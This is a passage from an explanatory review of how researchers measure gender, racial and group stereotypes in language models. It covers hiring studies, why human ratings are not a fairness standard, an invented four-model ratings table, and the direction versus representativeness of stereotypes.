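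*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) examines models' reasons for hiring decisions about matched CVs. With one of the two personas in the prompts, the reasons contained more language about agency for men and about warmth for women in all 30 combinations of model and race. Race had no such clear effect. With the other persona, 48 of 130 comparisons between races were significant, 27 in the direction of the stereotype and 21 against it.

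The leak argument is right that models often use stereotypes in other tasks. But how much they do so depends heavily on the task, the model and the prompt, so a researcher who wants to know how a model treats job applicants has to test it on job applications.

None of these studies measured harm to people. Ostrow and Lopez cite research showing that groups seen as low in both warmth and competence are more often targets of harassment and neglect. That research links people's stereotypes to their behaviour. A model's output can cause this kind of harm only if someone reads it or acts on it. Ostrow and Lopez also count demeaning portrayals as a harm in themselves. On that view, the stories are evidence of harm, but survey ratings that only researchers see hardly count as harm.

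### Human ratings are not a standard of fairness

The mean human rating of a group describes what a sample of people said about it, not how anyone ought to see it. If people look down on a group and a model's ratings match theirs exactly, the correlation is perfect and the model has reproduced their prejudice. Similarly, *StereoTales* treats its human ratings of harm as one possible reference point and not as a moral truth.

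Whether a model should match human ratings depends on what the model is for. A model that replaces survey respondents should reproduce their ratings, including their prejudices. A model that screens job applicants should treat equally qualified people the same, whatever the public thinks of their group. But if the question is how society views different groups, rating every group the same is inaccurate because society doesn't view them equally.

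Low agreement with human ratings does not show that a model is unbiased. It can result from noisy ratings, from refusals that affect some groups more than others, or from a prejudice that differs from people's. In the inkblot study, the models' predictions separated the groups much more sharply than people's predictions did, without reflecting real differences between the groups' answers. Zhao and colleagues call this stereotype hallucination. In such a case, low agreement with people would be a sign of more stereotyping.

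### Four combinations of order and gaps

A correlation is easier to interpret alongside the size of the gaps between groups. In this invented example, people and four models rate groups P, Q, R and S on competence. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest group means.

| Ratings from | P | Q | R | S | Rho with people | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | – | 2.0 |
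| Model A | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Model B | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Model D | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

Model A's ratings reflect the common stereotype about as strongly as people's ratings do. These ratings are an accurate answer if the question was about society's view of the groups, but they would be worrying if it was about what the groups are really like.

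Model B has the same order with much smaller gaps. These gaps would barely affect a decision that also weighs grades and experience. But if someone used the ratings to choose between otherwise equal candidates, S would beat P every time, as with Model A.

Model C separates the groups as strongly as Model A does, but puts R at the bottom instead of P. Because its order is unrelated to people's, someone who looked only at the correlation might consider it the least biased model. The next step is to repeat the questions in other wordings and check the refusals. If R stays at the bottom, Model C probably has a prejudice of its own that a comparison with human ratings would not have identified.

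Model D is the hardest to interpret. It may barely distinguish between the groups, or it may give safe answers to survey questions and behave differently elsewhere. Its ranking of the groups may also be random. If the ranking changes when the researcher repeats the survey, the correlation of 0 reflects noise. If it stays the same, the model has a weak preference that differs from people's.

### Whether more favourable ratings mean less bias

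Many models rate groups more favourably than people do. If a model rates every group higher by the same amount, the gaps between groups stay the same. For example, two groups with mean human ratings of 2.6 and 3.2 might get 3.1 and 3.7 from a model, which is still a gap of 0.6.

The increase could still matter in practice. If a rating of 3 is enough for a recommendation, only one group passed before and both pass now. But if there is only one place and it goes to the group with the higher rating, the outcome is the same as before. The increase might also make descriptions of the lower group kinder, which has some value in a story or a chatbot's answer.

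For this reason, the regional study measures bias by the differences between regions rather than by the average rating. GLM-5.2's mean competence rating fell by 0.74 of a point when the prompts were switched from Chinese to English, although the two sets of ratings still correlated at 0.83. The drop is unlikely to mean that the model was 0.74 of a point more prejudiced in English.

In GPT-3.5's competence ratings, by contrast, the lowest-rated groups rose most and the gaps between groups shrank, so its explicit ratings became less stereotyped. The model may still rely on the stereotype as much as before, since GPT-4 could pass explicit bias tests and still make stereotyped word associations.

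A favourable shift can also vary by topic. In their taxonomy of stereotypes, Nicolas and Caliskan scored answers about health from -1 (poor health) to 1 (good health). The average was -0.75 for people, -0.40 for ChatGPT 3.5 and -0.50 for Mixtral. The chatbots' answers were less negative than people's but still clearly negative, although they described the groups favourably on morality and ability.

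### What trait ratings leave out

Trait ratings measure where a group stands on a dimension the researcher has chosen, but not whether that dimension comes to mind when people think of the group. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, call the first direction and the second representativeness. Americans rate nurses and doctors similarly high on both warmth and competence on numerical scales, but when they describe the groups freely, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and competence for doctors.

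To test whether a model shows the same distinction, Nicolas and Caliskan had ChatGPT 3.5 list characteristics of the same 87 social categories as in their taxonomy. Representativeness was the share of answers that concerned a dimension, whether favourable or not, so "unintelligent" and "smart" both counted towards the representativeness of competence. Direction explained only about 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence, so how competent a group seems is a weak predictor of how central competence is to its stereotype.

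Comparing direction scores alone can hide a bias, as the results for surnames show. The competence direction scores of Hispanic and White surnames did not differ significantly (0.93 and 0.88), but 43% of the characteristics for White surnames were about competence, compared with 31% for Hispanic surnames. A model with this pattern might describe a Hispanic applicant as capable but mention ability less often than it would for a White applicant.

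Prominence also affects how much a rating matters. Nicolas and Caliskan had ChatGPT rate how favourably American society views each group. Higher competence went with a more favourable view for groups where competence was prominent, but made no significant difference for the others. A rank correlation gives every group equal weight, even those whose stereotype hardly involves competence.

Much of what a model associates with a group concerns neither warmth nor competence. In the taxonomy, these two dimensions accounted for about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. The rest concerned matters such as beliefs, status, appearance, emotions and health. A model could match people on warmth and competence for every group and still differ from them on all of these.
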